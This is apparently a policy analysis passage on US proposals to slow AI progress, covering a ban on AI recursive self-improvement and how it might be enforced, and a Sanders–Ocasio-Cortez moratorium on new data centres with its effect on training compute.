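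According to GovAI, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but companies can copy AI systems that do research and run them in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. If those systems built better successors, years of progress might take months or less.

A ban on this process would come closer to a speed limit than anything in the September bill. It would remove one cause of accelerating progress, though it would not cap growth and human researchers could continue. By METR's estimate, without AI's contribution, Anthropic's rate of improvement would fall from 2 times the earlier rate to between 1 and 1.5 times. That assumes the company could not make up the loss by hiring more people.

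Enforcing the ban would require distinguishing a tool that helps a researcher from a system that does the research. When asked on the podcast how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. If the shorter bill simply copied the first precursor trait, deciding whether Claude had that trait would still be difficult. Casar's wording was more modest, since he wanted to stop self-improvement from continuing "unabated" until people had better control. A law could do that by limiting how much research AI may do without close supervision, or by making companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days.

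### Stopping construction instead of training

Sanders had proposed another way to slow AI on 25 March, six months before the superintelligence bill, when he introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, developed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The sponsors also wanted to protect workers, local communities and the environment, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The moratorium would start as soon as the bill became law.

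The moratorium would restrict compute growth without setting a rate, because training runs can only use installed chips. Suppose a company's data centres can perform 10^27 operations a year, and its largest training run uses a tenth of that. Without new data centres, the company could still make its largest run ten times bigger by using every chip for a year. If its runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach that size in about 17 months (log 10 ÷ log 5 years), and the company would run out of capacity sooner if it kept some chips for its customers.

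After that, a company's training runs could grow only if it trained for longer, rented capacity from others or installed faster chips. Installing faster chips would be difficult because the moratorium would also cover upgrades to existing data centres. The moratorium would therefore have little effect on the size of the largest runs at first, but would later limit the compute available each year. The superintelligence bill's pause would stop large runs immediately while letting companies build data centres to use after it ended.

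Companies could also build abroad. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argued that China was not slowing down and that stopping investment would mean economic decline. The moratorium bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. This would make moving abroad harder but would not stop China from using chips it made itself.

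*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quoted industry leaders in support of the moratorium. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. These statements better support an international agreement than a moratorium that the United States would begin alone.
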